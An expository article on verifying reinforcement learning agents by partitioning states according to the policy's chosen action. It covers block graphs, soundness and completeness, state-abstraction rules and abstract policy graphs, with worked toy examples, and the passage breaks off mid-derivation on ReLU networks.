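# Verifying reinforcement learning agents by partitioning states according to their actions

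## Learned policies, state partitions and what soundness means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a numerical reward guides training towards behaviour that scores well. The trained agent is usually a neural network that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. An agent with a high average reward may still fly one aircraft into another. Verification aims to prove mathematically that such failures cannot happen in any possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone has tried.

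The main difficulty is the number of situations, or states, that an agent can be in. A state might consist of a position, a speed and a heading, and since these are real numbers, there are infinitely many states. One family of methods divides the states into finitely many sets according to the actions that the agent takes in them. A small graph with these sets as its nodes then represents the agent and its surroundings, and a computer searches the graph for a route to an unsafe set. The search is easy, but it is hard to make sure that a proof about the graph also holds for the agent. A graph is called *sound* if such proofs do hold for the agent.

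### The agent and its environment

Researchers usually describe an agent's environment as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines this as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state), a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training uses the reward function and discount factor, but verification does not. Proving that something never happens requires only knowing which transitions are possible, while bounding the chance of failure also requires their probabilities. The description of what each action does in each state is called the *environment model*, and the verifier takes it as given.

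The *policy* is the function from states to actions that the agent has learned. A typical network returns one score per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*). π(s) denotes the action that the policy picks in state s. The *action region* of an action is the set of states in which the policy picks it. The *closed loop* is the policy and its environment running together, with each action changing the state that the policy receives next. Following *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), it can be defined exactly as the set of moves from s to s′ under action a that the environment allows and for which π(s) = a.

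A system with ten states is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. Number the states 0 to 9. The action "up" adds 2 and is unavailable at 8 and 9. The action "down" subtracts 4 and is unavailable below 4. The policy picks up at 0 to 5 and down at 6 to 9, so the closed loop has exactly one move out of each state:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
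| Action | up | up | up | up | up | up | down | down | down | down |
| Next state | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The agent starts at state 0, and the unsafe states are 7 and 8. It visits 0, 2, 4, 6 and then repeats 2, 4, 6 forever. It is easy to see from the table that this agent is safe, so it is a good test of methods that look only at sets of states.

A *safety property* consists of a set of start states and a set of unsafe states, and it holds when no run from a start state reaches an unsafe state. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, similarly describes safety as the requirement that a program not reach a bad state. The property does not require the agent to achieve anything. Vinzent and colleagues let a policy pick an unavailable action, which ends the run, and a run that ends before reaching an unsafe state counts as safe. For example,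 a policy that picked down at 0 would never move, so it would satisfy the property.

### One decision or a whole run

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single decision. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right and has an obstacle straight ahead. The property to verify is that the policy never picks forward for any sensor reading within a small distance of the expected one. A verifier can settle this by analysing the network without an environment model, and according to the survey, such checks are the most mature part of the field. A different kind of property covers whole runs, such as that the closed loop never reaches a collision from any start state, however long it runs.

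In the ten-state system, a true claim about single decisions does not guarantee a safe run. "The policy never picks up at 6 or above" is true whether the run starts at 0 or 1, but the run from 1 is 1, 3, 5, 7, which is unsafe.

Using the environment model for one step helps only partly. If no safe state moved directly into an unsafe one, every run from a safe start would be safe. That condition fails here because safe state 5 moves to unsafe state 7, yet the run from 0 is safe because it never visits 5. In physical systems, the condition often cannot realistically hold. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) mentions a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for its brakes. The car's state is still safe because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash, and the decision that caused it was made many steps earlier.

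The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers proposed compressing its large rule table into neural networks. A typical property from the literature on these networks is that they command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) argue that such properties cannot prove the system safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the command and on later commands. They analysed the closed loop under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight, and still found collisions. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also argues that human designers, who choose which input-output properties to check, have no principled way to choose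 them without a model of the motion.

### Blocks and edges

A *partition* divides the states into non-overlapping sets, called *blocks*, that together contain every state. Blocks that are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit on each variable, are called cells in the literature. The *block graph* has one node per block, and it has an edge from block B to block C if the action the policy picks in at least one state in B can lead to a state in C. If a move has several possible outcomes, each one counts. A block is a start block if it contains at least one start state, and an unsafe block if it contains at least one unsafe state.

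A single state in B is enough to create an edge. The standard name for this construction is existential abstraction, which *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) also uses. The framework comes from *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994), which applied it to ordinary programs and circuits.

Each edge combines the action the policy picks with where that action leads. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analyses the network and the dynamics separately. Either part may take too much computation to work out exactly, so verifiers often use an *over-approximation*, a description that contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. Kresse and colleagues do this for the motion. Given a box of states and an action, they compute a set that contains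 every state the system could be in at the next decision, and split that set along the cell boundaries. They compute another set for the time between decisions, because a car that is clear of the wall at every decision may still have touched it in between.

Missing edges can make a safety proof wrong, while extra edges can only prevent it from succeeding. Suppose an engineer builds the graph for the ten-state agent from recordings of its run from 0, grouping states 0 to 5 into one block. State 5 never occurs in the recordings, so the graph lacks the edge from 5 to 7. Anyone who used this graph to judge a run from 1 would declare an unsafe run safe.

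### Why an unreachable unsafe block proves safety

Write b(s) for the block that contains state s. The whole argument rests on one claim: if s₀, s₁, …, sₙ is a run of the closed loop from a start state, then b(s₀), b(s₁), …, b(sₙ) is a path in the block graph from a start block. (A path may visit a block repeatedly, and an edge may lead from a block to itself.)

The proof is by induction on the number of moves n. For n = 0 the run consists of the start state s₀ alone, and b(s₀) is a start block because it contains s₀. Suppose the claim holds for all runs of n moves, and take a run with one more move, from sₙ to sₙ₊₁. By assumption the blocks up to b(sₙ) form a path. The state sₙ lies in b(sₙ), and under the action π(sₙ) it moves to sₙ₊₁, which lies in b(sₙ₊₁), so the rule for edges puts an edge from b(sₙ) to b(sₙ₊₁). This edge extends the path to b(sₙ₊₁).

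If a run reached an unsafe state u, the graph would contain a path from a start block to b(u), which is an unsafe block. So if the search finds no path from a start block to an unsafe block, no run can reach an unsafe state. Vinzent and colleagues state this for neural policies as the proposition that a policy is safe if the abstraction of the closed loop is safe.

The induction puts no limit on n, so the proof covers runs of any length, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) names as a strength of discrete abstractions. The search still ends because the graph is finite. The set of reached blocks eventually stops growing, and then no edge leads out of it. Kresse and colleagues apply the same idea to boxes. If all the states reachable at one step were already reachable at the step before, and the verifier has found no unsafe state so far, the certificate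 holds for all time.

The argument depends on the environment model, because a move missing from the model will also be missing from the graph, but not on how the policy was produced or what is inside the network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of verification in robotics, says that discrete abstractions give strong guarantees but calls the assumption that they model the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". It also criticizes their size, because their complexity tends to explode.

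### Three blocks and a false alarm

Divide the ten states into {0–5}, {6, 9} and {7, 8}. This partition separates the unsafe states from the safe ones. It also respects the policy, which picks up throughout {0–5} and down throughout the rest, so each block is a *single-action block*, one in which the policy picks the same action in every state. The edges are:

- from {0–5} to itself (for instance 0 to 2), to {6, 9} (4 to 6) and to {7, 8} (5 to 7);
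- from {6, 9} to {0–5} (6 to 2 and 9 to 5);
- from {7, 8} to {0–5} (7 to 3 and 8 to 4).

The start block has an edge straight into the unsafe block, so the proof fails even though the danger is not real. The agent begins at 0, but the edge exists only because of 5, which is in the same block. An unsafe path in the block graph that no real run follows is a *false alarm*, usually called a spurious counterexample in the literature. Other names can mislead because they depend on the question being asked. Clarke and colleagues speak of "false negative" techniques because their question is whether the property holds, and the wrong answer is no. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) calls the same event a false positive because its question is whether an error state is reachable.

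Isolating state 5 by splitting {0–5} into {0–4} and {5} does not remove the false alarm, because 3 still moves to 5 and the path now runs from {0–4} through {5} to {7, 8}. The choice of where to split can matter even for states that have no bearing on the false alarm. In a small example from *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), the placement of two such states determines whether another round of splitting is necessary.

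### Five blocks and a proof

State 0 differs from state 5 because the agent stays on even numbers when it starts from 0, so we can use the blocks {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {6}, {9} and {7, 8}. The start block {0, 2, 4} has edges to itself and to {6}, and the only edge out of {6} leads back to {0, 2, 4}. The search therefore reaches only these two blocks, both of which are safe. The graph still has an edge from {1, 3, 5} to {7, 8}, but it doesn't affect the result because no reachable block leads to {1, 3, 5}. By the induction argument, the agent is safe when it starts from 0, 2, 4 or 6. Splitting blocks to remove false alarms is called *refinement*, and some methods derive the splits automatically from the false alarm itself.

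The proof works only because each edge belongs to the action that the policy picks. If the edges stood for every available action, the path 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 would reach an unsafe state, because the action up is available at 6 and leads to 8. No refinement would remove this path, even one that put each of the ten states in its own block, because the environment permits the run, although this agent never takes it. If a proof that ignored the policy succeeded, it would hold for every agent in that environment.

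Verification can also lose track of which state in a block takes which action. One method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) first determines which actions are possible somewhere in each cell. In the partition {0, 2}, {4, 6}, {1, 3, 5}, {9}, {7, 8}, both up and down are possible in {4, 6}, because the policy chooses up at 4 and down at 6. A verifier that uses only this information must include the move up from 6 to 8, which causes a false alarm. With exact edges, the same partition proves safety, since 4 moves to 6 and 6 moves to 2. This mismatch cannot arise in a block with a single action, which is a good reason to partition the state space along the boundaries of the action regions.

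### Claims that some run exists

The induction argument carries over claims about all runs from the three-block graph to the closed loop, but not claims that some run exists. Suppose that 9 were the agent's goal. The block {6, 9} is reachable from the start in the three-block graph, but no state in the closed loop moves to 9, so the agent can never get there. Similarly, the edge from {0–5} to itself creates a path that stays in that block for ever, while every real run leaves it within three moves. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) gives an example of a system in which no state moves to itself but whose abstraction has such loops.

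Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* gives the general rule for temporal logic, the formal language in which verifiers write claims about runs. Claims built only from "on every run" hold in the real system if they hold in the abstract model, while claims built only from "on some run" hold in the abstract model if they hold in the real system. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one successor, so claims beyond safety need more care when the policy can get stuck.

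Loops can also make true claims about all runs fail in the graph. Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Merging green and yellow into one block, "go", gives the graph an endless path that never leaves "go". The claim that the light always turns red again therefore fails in the graph, although it is true of the light. This is another false alarm, this time for a claim about what must eventually happen.

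A verifier needs stricter edges to prove that a run exists. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* distinguishes "may" edges from "must" edges. There is a may edge from B to C if at least one state in B has a move into C, and a must edge if every state in B has one. A path of must edges guarantees a real run from each state in its first block. In the three-block graph, the edges out of {6, 9} and {7, 8} are must edges, but none of the three edges out of {0–5} is.

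A partition is *stable* if all states in a block take the same action and move to the same block (or, if moves are random, to the same blocks with the same probabilities). With deterministic moves, every edge is then a must edge, and a property expressed in terms of blocks holds in the block graph if and only if it holds in the original model. In Grumberg's terms, this is strong preservation. Ordinary block graphs offer only weak preservation, where a proof carries over to the original model but a failed proof is inconclusive.

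Making a partition stable can require as many blocks as there are states. If we start from the three blocks above and split until the partition is stable, 4 and 5 first separate from 0, 1, 2 and 3, because they move out of {0–5}. Next, 2 and 3 separate from 0 and 1, and the blocks {6, 9} and {7, 8} break up. Finally, 0 and 1 separate, which leaves ten blocks of one state each. The five-block partition is not stable, because 4 moves to {6} while 0 and 2 stay in {0, 2, 4}, but it still proves safety.

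### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it proves everything that is true. A program that always returned "not proven" would be sound but useless, while one that always returned "safe" would be complete but dangerous, because it would also label unsafe agents safe. The block graph with three blocks is sound, but it is incomplete because it fails to prove that a safe agent is safe.

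Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller that passes their check is safe, but one that fails may still be safe. They cite a known reason why some incompleteness is unavoidable: no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable in sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

Authors may mean different things by a "complete" method. In Albarghouthi's textbook, "complete verification" refers to techniques that translate a neural network and a property of it into constraints and solve them, while techniques based on abstraction are "approximate". A complete answer about one network evaluation leaves open the question about whole runs. The refinement method of Clarke and colleagues is complete for finite systems and for properties whose violations take the form of a path or a loop, meaning that it either proves such a property or finds a real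 violation. Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to a grid before the network receives it. They prove that repeatedly refining the grid eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves that the system with rounding is safe.

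## Grouping states by the chosen action alone

In a single-action block, the action is known but the next block may not be, because two states that share an action can have quite different futures. Researchers encountered this problem long before anyone tried to verify neural policies, because they wanted agents to learn faster by treating many states as one. They worked out which states an agent can merge without harm. Their results also explain why the graphs people draw to summarize a trained agent are poor safety proofs.

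### Ignoring what does not change the best action

In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) studied agents whose state consists of several variables. They call a set of variables *policy irrelevant* at a state if some optimal policy assigns the same action to that state and to every state that differs from it only in those variables. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward from every state.

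The formal version uses Q-values, where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Let X be the set of variables to keep and Y the set to drop. Y is policy irrelevant at s if the same action a is optimal in every state s′ that agrees with s on X, meaning that Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every such s′ and every action a′.

Jong and Stone's test case was a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, which picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. Until the passenger is on board, the destination doesn't affect where the taxi should go. Jong and Stone trained 25 agents independently with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q\* from experience, and ran a statistical test on the results. According to the test, when the passenger was waiting at the upper-left landmark, the destination was irrelevant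 wherever the taxi was. When the passenger was inside, the destination was relevant at all but four positions, where driving north was a best move whatever the destination. Agents that reused such findings on ten-by-ten grids with new obstacles converged much faster than agents that did not.

The taxi example also shows why this grouping makes verification difficult. Two states may differ only in the destination while the passenger is still waiting. The best actions from both are the same until the pick-up, after which the taxi should drive to a different corner in each case. A block that merges the two states preserves the current action but loses the destination, which determines where the run will end.

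### Five rules for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) includes policy irrelevance among five rules for grouping the states of a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) lists the rules from finest to coarsest. Any grouping that satisfies one rule also satisfies every coarser one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) reports the results of solving the merged problem exactly and of running Q-learning on it.

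| Two states may share a block only if they have the same… | Solving the merged problem | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| reward for each action, and probability of moving to each block | gives an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-value for each action under every policy | gives an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| optimal Q-value for each action | gives an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
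| optimal action and optimal value | gives an optimal policy | may not converge, but the highest-valued actions are optimal |
| optimal action | can give a suboptimal policy | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The top rule resembles the definition of a stable partition, but it is stricter because it applies to every available action, not only the one that the policy picks. The bottom rule is policy irrelevance. The convergence problem in the fourth row disappears if the agent collects its experience with a fixed policy.

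Coarser rules give smaller problems, and Walsh and colleagues built a grid world to show by how much. Its states have a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter, and the colour and the counter can each take d values. Without merging, the number of states grows with d². The rule on optimal Q-values drops the counter, so the number grows with d. The rule on optimal action and value also drops the colour, so the number no longer depends on d. The rule on optimal action alone drops the vertical position too, but planning with only the horizontal position gives a suboptimal policy for the full problem.

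### Why the last rule fails

Jong and Stone explain the failure with an example of four states, each described by two binary variables, X and Y. There are two actions, drawn as a solid and a dashed arrow. From either state with X = 0, the solid action earns 0 and leads to a state where both actions earn 3. The dashed action earns 1 and leads to a state where the solid action earns 0 and the dashed action earns 1. Both of the states reached have X = 1 and differ only in Y. The episode ends after the second action.

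The best first action is solid, which leads to a total of 3, while starting with dashed earns at most 2. At the second step, dashed is an optimal action in both states. So "solid when X = 0, dashed when X = 1" is an optimal policy. This policy does not depend on Y, so Y is policy irrelevant everywhere.

If we merge the states that differ only in Y, the learner assigns a single value v to the merged state with X = 1. The solid action at X = 0 is then worth 0 + v and the dashed action 1 + v, so the agent chooses dashed whatever v is and receives a total of 2. The merged states can still express the optimal policy, but the learner no longer has the information it needs to find it. Abel makes the general point that an agent can learn good behaviour only if the abstraction can represent it, but that this is not enough. The rule on optimal action *and* value avoids the error, because the two second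 states are worth 3 and 1 and so cannot share a block.

Jong and Stone still used policy irrelevance in the taxi experiments, but they applied each merged view only inside an *option*, an action that follows its own policy for several steps. The agent learned when to use each option as it did with any other action, so it could stop using harmful options.

### The action an agent takes

Verification has to cover the actions a trained agent chooses, rather than the optimal ones, because the agent's bad choices are the most likely to cause a crash. The idea that carries over to verification is *π-irrelevance*, which *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines for any given policy π. A grouping is π-irrelevant if π gives each action the same probability in any two states in the same block. When π picks a single action in each state, this means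 that every block is a single-action block.

Hao and colleagues used data collected by one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. For this, they required the blocks to satisfy both π-irrelevance and the Markov property, which means that, given the current block and action, the next block and the reward do not depend on what happened earlier. Their main error formula assumes both conditions. π-irrelevance does not guarantee the Markov property because it concerns only which action the policy chooses, not what the action leads to.

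Fixing the policy removes the danger in the four-state example, since nobody relearns the actions on the merged states. An agent that takes the solid action and then the dashed one still earns 3. But someone who knew only the merged graph could not tell whether the second reward would be 3 or 1 and would have to allow for both, which is also how false alarms arise.

### Splitting until the blocks are stable

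An obvious repair is to group states by the agent's chosen action, then repeatedly split any block whose states move to different blocks until no more splits are necessary. The ten-state agent from the previous section, which chooses "up" in states 0 to 5 and "down" in states 6 to 9, is small enough to do this by hand. The table starts with states grouped by action alone, without separating the unsafe states 7 and 8 from the safe ones.

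| Round | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Start | {0–5}, {6–9} |
| 1 | {0–3}, {4, 5}, {6–9} |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}, {8, 9} |
| 3 | no change |

The splitting stops at five pairs of states, which form a graph. The pair {0, 1} leads to {2, 3}, then {4, 5}, then {6, 7}, and then back to {2, 3}, while {8, 9} leads to {4, 5}. The graph predicts the agent's actions perfectly. From both 0 and 1, the agent goes up, up, up, down, and then repeats up, up, down forever.

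State 0 is a safe start, but state 1 leads to the unsafe state 7 in three moves. The two share a block because the agent takes the same actions from both at every step. The graph is still sound, since it contains a path from {0, 1} to the block containing 7. But it can't be used to prove that the agent is safe when it starts in state 0, and splitting blocks further by action won't help.

Keeping the unsafe states apart solves that problem, but the splitting then produces ten single-state blocks, as in the previous section, although five blocks are enough for the safety proof. Some of the extra splits come from timing. The agent reaches state 6 in one move from 4, two from 2 and three from 0. A stable partition has to preserve this difference, but a safety property doesn't depend on it, so a verifier can leave 0, 2 and 4 in one block.

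### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, built graphs of this kind to explain agents to people. Most explanation methods of the time showed which inputs had influenced a single decision. They argued that a human supervisor also needs to know what the agent will do next, and proposed the *Abstract Policy Graph*. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

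Ideally, two states belong in the same group if the agent is about equally likely to take each action at every future step. For the ten-state agent, this rule produces exactly the five pairs above. Checking the rule directly means looking at all possible futures, so the APG Gen algorithm instead uses the agent's value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from each state. Many training methods already produce one. The reasoning is that states with similar values probably lead to similar outcomes, and that the agent probably treats them alike.

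APG Gen takes a policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. States have to consist of yes-or-no features. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It discards each transition whose action differs from the one the policy would pick, since these come from earlier versions of the agent.
2. It sorts the remaining transitions into one group per action.
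3. For each group, it calculates how much each feature matters to the value.
4. It takes the feature with the highest importance in any group and splits that group in two, according to whether the feature is present. It recalculates and repeats until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.
5. It labels the edge from one group to another with the fraction of the first group's transitions that end in the second. Transitions that finish the task go to an extra node.

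The importance of feature f in group c is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the fractions of the group without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those two parts. The algorithm ignores the sign. A feature scores zero if it is the same throughout the group, or if the average value is the same with and without it.

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on a made-up manufacturing task called PrereqWorld, in which making an item may use up other items. One small instance has four items, and the goal is to make item 1. Items 1 and 2 each require items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Every action gives a reward of -1 unless it finishes the task. An agent that starts with nothing can finish fastest by making item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again (because making item 3 used up the first one), and then item 1.

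This instance has eight unfinished states. Suppose the data contain one transition from each, and let ε be 0.5. The algorithm first sorts the states by action into three groups: "make 1" when items 3 and 4 are both in hand, "make 3" when item 4 is in hand but item 3 is not, and "make 4" when item 4 is missing. The "make 4" group has four states. Those without item 3 have value −3 and those with it have value −1, so the importance of item 3 is (−3 + 1) × √(½ × ½) = −1. Its absolute value exceeds ε, so the algorithm splits the group. Item 2 has importance 0, so it never causes a split. The result is a chain of four nodes, "make 4, make 3, make 4, make 1", whose edges all have probability 1.

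Grouping by action alone would have left a single "make 4" node, leading to "make 3" or "make 1" with probability ½ each. The split by value recovered the order of the plan. A person can also see that the agent correctly ignores item 2, which is useless for making item 1.

### How well the graphs predict

The experiments used 100 random instances of PrereqWorld for each measurement. One experiment tested whether the graph correctly identifies which features affect the agent's behaviour in a given state. Its instances had 15 items, and therefore 32,768 states. When APG Gen had transitions from only 10% of the unfinished states, it classified over 93% of features correctly. With transitions from 80% of them, it classified 98.7% correctly. Topin and Veloso think the remaining errors come from the greedy order of the splits.

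They also used the graphs to predict the agent's action several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when actions had fixed outcomes. When items were used up at random, accuracy fell steadily as the predictions reached further ahead. They then increased the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824 and counted the nodes in the graphs. The number of states doubled with each added item, but the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items. At worst, the running time grows with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of transitions.

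These are good results for a summary, but the test conditions were favorable. The states were described by yes-or-no features that matched the structure of the task. The policies and value functions came from value iteration, a planning method that computes them from the known model, rather than from a neural network with uneven estimates.

The importance formula also considers only one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a group's states are divided equally among the four combinations of two features. States with both features or neither have value 0, and states with exactly one have value −10. For each feature, the average value is −5 both among the states that have it and among those that don't, so both features have importance 0. The algorithm therefore does not split the group, even though its states have very different values.

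### Averaged edges

Each edge probability is a weighted average of the transition probabilities of the states in a group. In Abel's general form, each state s has a weight w(s), and the weights in a group add up to 1. Topin and Veloso base each state's weight on how often it occurs in the data.

The ten-state agent shows what this does to a safety estimate. Use the blocks {0–5}, {6, 9} and {7, 8}, and weight all states in a block equally. Of the six states in {0–5}, four stay in the block, one (state 4) moves to {6, 9} and one (state 5) moves to {7, 8}. So the edges have probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and {6, 9} returns to {0–5} with probability 1. The chance of entering the unsafe block for the first time is then:

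- 1/6 at the first step;
- 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9 at the second step;
- 11/18 × 1/6 = 11/108 at the third step, where 11/18 is the chance of being in {0–5} after two steps (2/3 × 2/3 for staying there, plus 1/6 for leaving and coming back).

These add up to 41/108, or about 38%. The true chance of failure is 0 from state 0 and 1 from state 1, so the figure is much too high for the first and much too low for the second, and it can't serve as an upper or lower bound for both. Over an unlimited number of steps, the chance computed from the graph is 1, even for the agent that starts at state 0 and never fails.

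The figure of 41/108 is wrong even for a start state picked at random from {0–5}. States 1, 3 and 5 all reach an unsafe state within three moves and states 0, 2 and 4 never do, so the true figure is 1/2. The average is correct only for the first step. After that, the states that remain in the block are no longer an even mixture of all six, but the graph still uses the average over all six. Topin and Veloso call this a simplifying Markov assumption and designed the prediction experiment to measure the error it causes.

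Such errors are tolerable in an explanation, because it is useful for a supervisor to know that the agent usually makes item 3 next, even if the exact percentage is off. But a verifier has to cover the worst state in the block, so it must replace the average with a range. For the edge from {0–5} to {7, 8}, the range is 0 to 1, because that transition never happens from state 0 and always happens from state 5. Verifiers of cart-pole controllers compute such ranges.

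### Sampled edges

Averaging distorts the numbers on the edges but keeps every edge, while sampling can leave edges out. The graph in the previous section built only from recordings of the run from 0 lacks the edge from 5 to 7, so state 1 wrongly appears safe.

Longer recordings from the same start would not help, since they would repeat the same states. Recordings from many different starting states would help, as would transitions left over from training, which APG Gen accepts. But even a large sample can leave out states. In Topin and Veloso's prediction experiment, the data covered half of the unfinished states. If only one state in a system has a dangerous move, a random sample of half the states has a 50% chance of missing it.

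If a sample contained every state and every possible outcome of its action, the graph would have all the edges that the soundness argument requires, and a search for unsafe paths would be valid regardless of the numbers on the edges. Such a sample is possible for ten states, but not for an agent whose state includes a position and a speed, because no recording can contain infinitely many states. A verifier for that kind of agent has to analyze whole sets of states at once.

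### Graphs in human terms

Later methods tried to make the nodes easier to understand. CAPS, which McCalmon and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups recorded states with a clustering method based on decision trees and estimates the transitions between the groups. It labels each group in natural language using yes-or-no statements the user defines. The user can choose a smaller graph that is easier to read or a larger one that is more accurate.

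Other researchers let people define the groups themselves. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, trace this approach to work by Hayes and Shah in 2017. A person writes *predicates*, statements that are true or false of each state, and all states with the same true predicates form one node. A program then records the agent's behaviour and counts how often each action and each next node follows a given node. These counts can be used to work out when the agent takes a certain action, or what it will do in a certain situation. A variant by Liu and colleagues in 2023 derives the predicates automatically by growing a decision tree that separates states with different actions. With this method, a predicate such as "high sugar" may depend on an arbitrary threshold that means little to the reader.

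Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed their version for agents that nobody can inspect. It needs only full or partial observations of what the agent does, with no access to the policy, the reward or the training process. A person proposes predicates, checks measures of how clear and how reliable the resulting graph is, and revises the predicates if necessary. The person then proposes goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the method calculates how well the agent's behaviour in each state fits them.

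All these graphs are built from counted transitions, so the objections to averaged and sampled edges apply to them as well. However, predicates can separate states in which the agent takes the same action, such as 0 and 1 in the ten-state system, which the predicate "the state is an even number" separates. Grouping states by this predicate and the agent's action, with the unsafe states separated, gives the blocks {0, 2, 4}, {6}, {8}, {1, 3, 5}, {7} and {9}. These six blocks prove that the agent is safe when it starts from 0, provided that the edges are exact rather than counted.

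### Whether actions are too fine a unit

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that grouping states by action explains an agent well. They grant that it is precise but consider it "too granular a view". Their example is Four Rooms, a grid of four walled rooms connected by doors, in which the agent has to reach a corner. When each cell is coloured by the agent's action there, the colours are scattered over the map, and it is hard to see any plan in them.

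Their method, SSX, groups states that the policy is likely to travel between, whether or not their actions match. It then picks out states in each group that many of the paths leaving the group pass through. In Four Rooms, the groups are the four rooms and the selected states are the doors, so the explanation is that the agent heads for the door that leads towards the goal. Luss and colleagues also ran a user study and report that people understood policies better this way. They suspect this is because intermediate goals are easier to follow than single moves.

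In Four Rooms, a room is a connected area with a purpose, whereas the set of all cells where the agent goes left is not. The complaint is about this difference rather than the number of groups, since there are four actions and four rooms, so both methods use four colours. Topin and Veloso's graphs avoid part of this problem because they also split states by value. In PrereqWorld, for example, the two "make 4" nodes have the same action but are for different steps of the plan.

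Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues agree that people would rather hear about goals than about single actions, but they add the goals to a graph that still records the actions. They also point out that making an explanation easier to understand tends to make it less reliable, and that the simplest description of an agent may be misleading.

The finer partition is useful for verification because a block that covers a whole room mixes cells with different actions, which can cause false alarms that single-action blocks avoid.

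## Computing the region of states where a network picks each action

To build single-action blocks, a verifier must determine which actions a neural network can pick within a box of states. It does this by analyzing the network's formula over the whole box at once. Repeating this across the state space maps the regions where the network picks each action.

### Comparing scores

Suppose a network has two actions, "left" and "right", and picks left when their scores tie. Its choice depends only on d, the score of left minus the score of right. If d is at least 0 everywhere in a box of states, the network always picks left there. If d is negative everywhere in the box, it always picks right.

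With more actions, left is the only possible action if it scores higher than every other action throughout the box, and it cannot occur if some other action scores higher than it throughout. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) adds an output to the network that subtracts one score from the other, using weights of 1 and −1, so the verifier only has to find the sign of a single number.

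Most of these methods were designed for ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods work. Let x range from 0 to 4 and y from −4 to 4, with

h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, x − y),

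score(left) = h₁ + 3, score(right) = h₂.

The difference is d = h₁ − h₂ + 3. Does the network always pick left in the upper half of this space, where y is between 0 and 4?

### Exact answers

A satisfiability solver looks for a state in the box with d < 0. In the upper half, x + y is never negative, so h₁ = x + y. The neuron h₂ can be on or off, which leaves two cases:

- If x ≥ y, then h₂ = x − y and d = 2y + 3. This is negative only if y < −1.5, which is outside the box.
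- If x < y, then h₂ = 0 and d = x + y + 3, which is positive throughout the box.

Neither case contains a state with d < 0, so the network always picks left. If the solver had found such a state, it would have returned it as a counterexample.

A mixed-integer solver handles the same choice with a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. For h₂, the sum z = x − y lies between −4 and 4, and the constraints are

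h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 4δ, h₂ ≤ z + 4(1 − δ).

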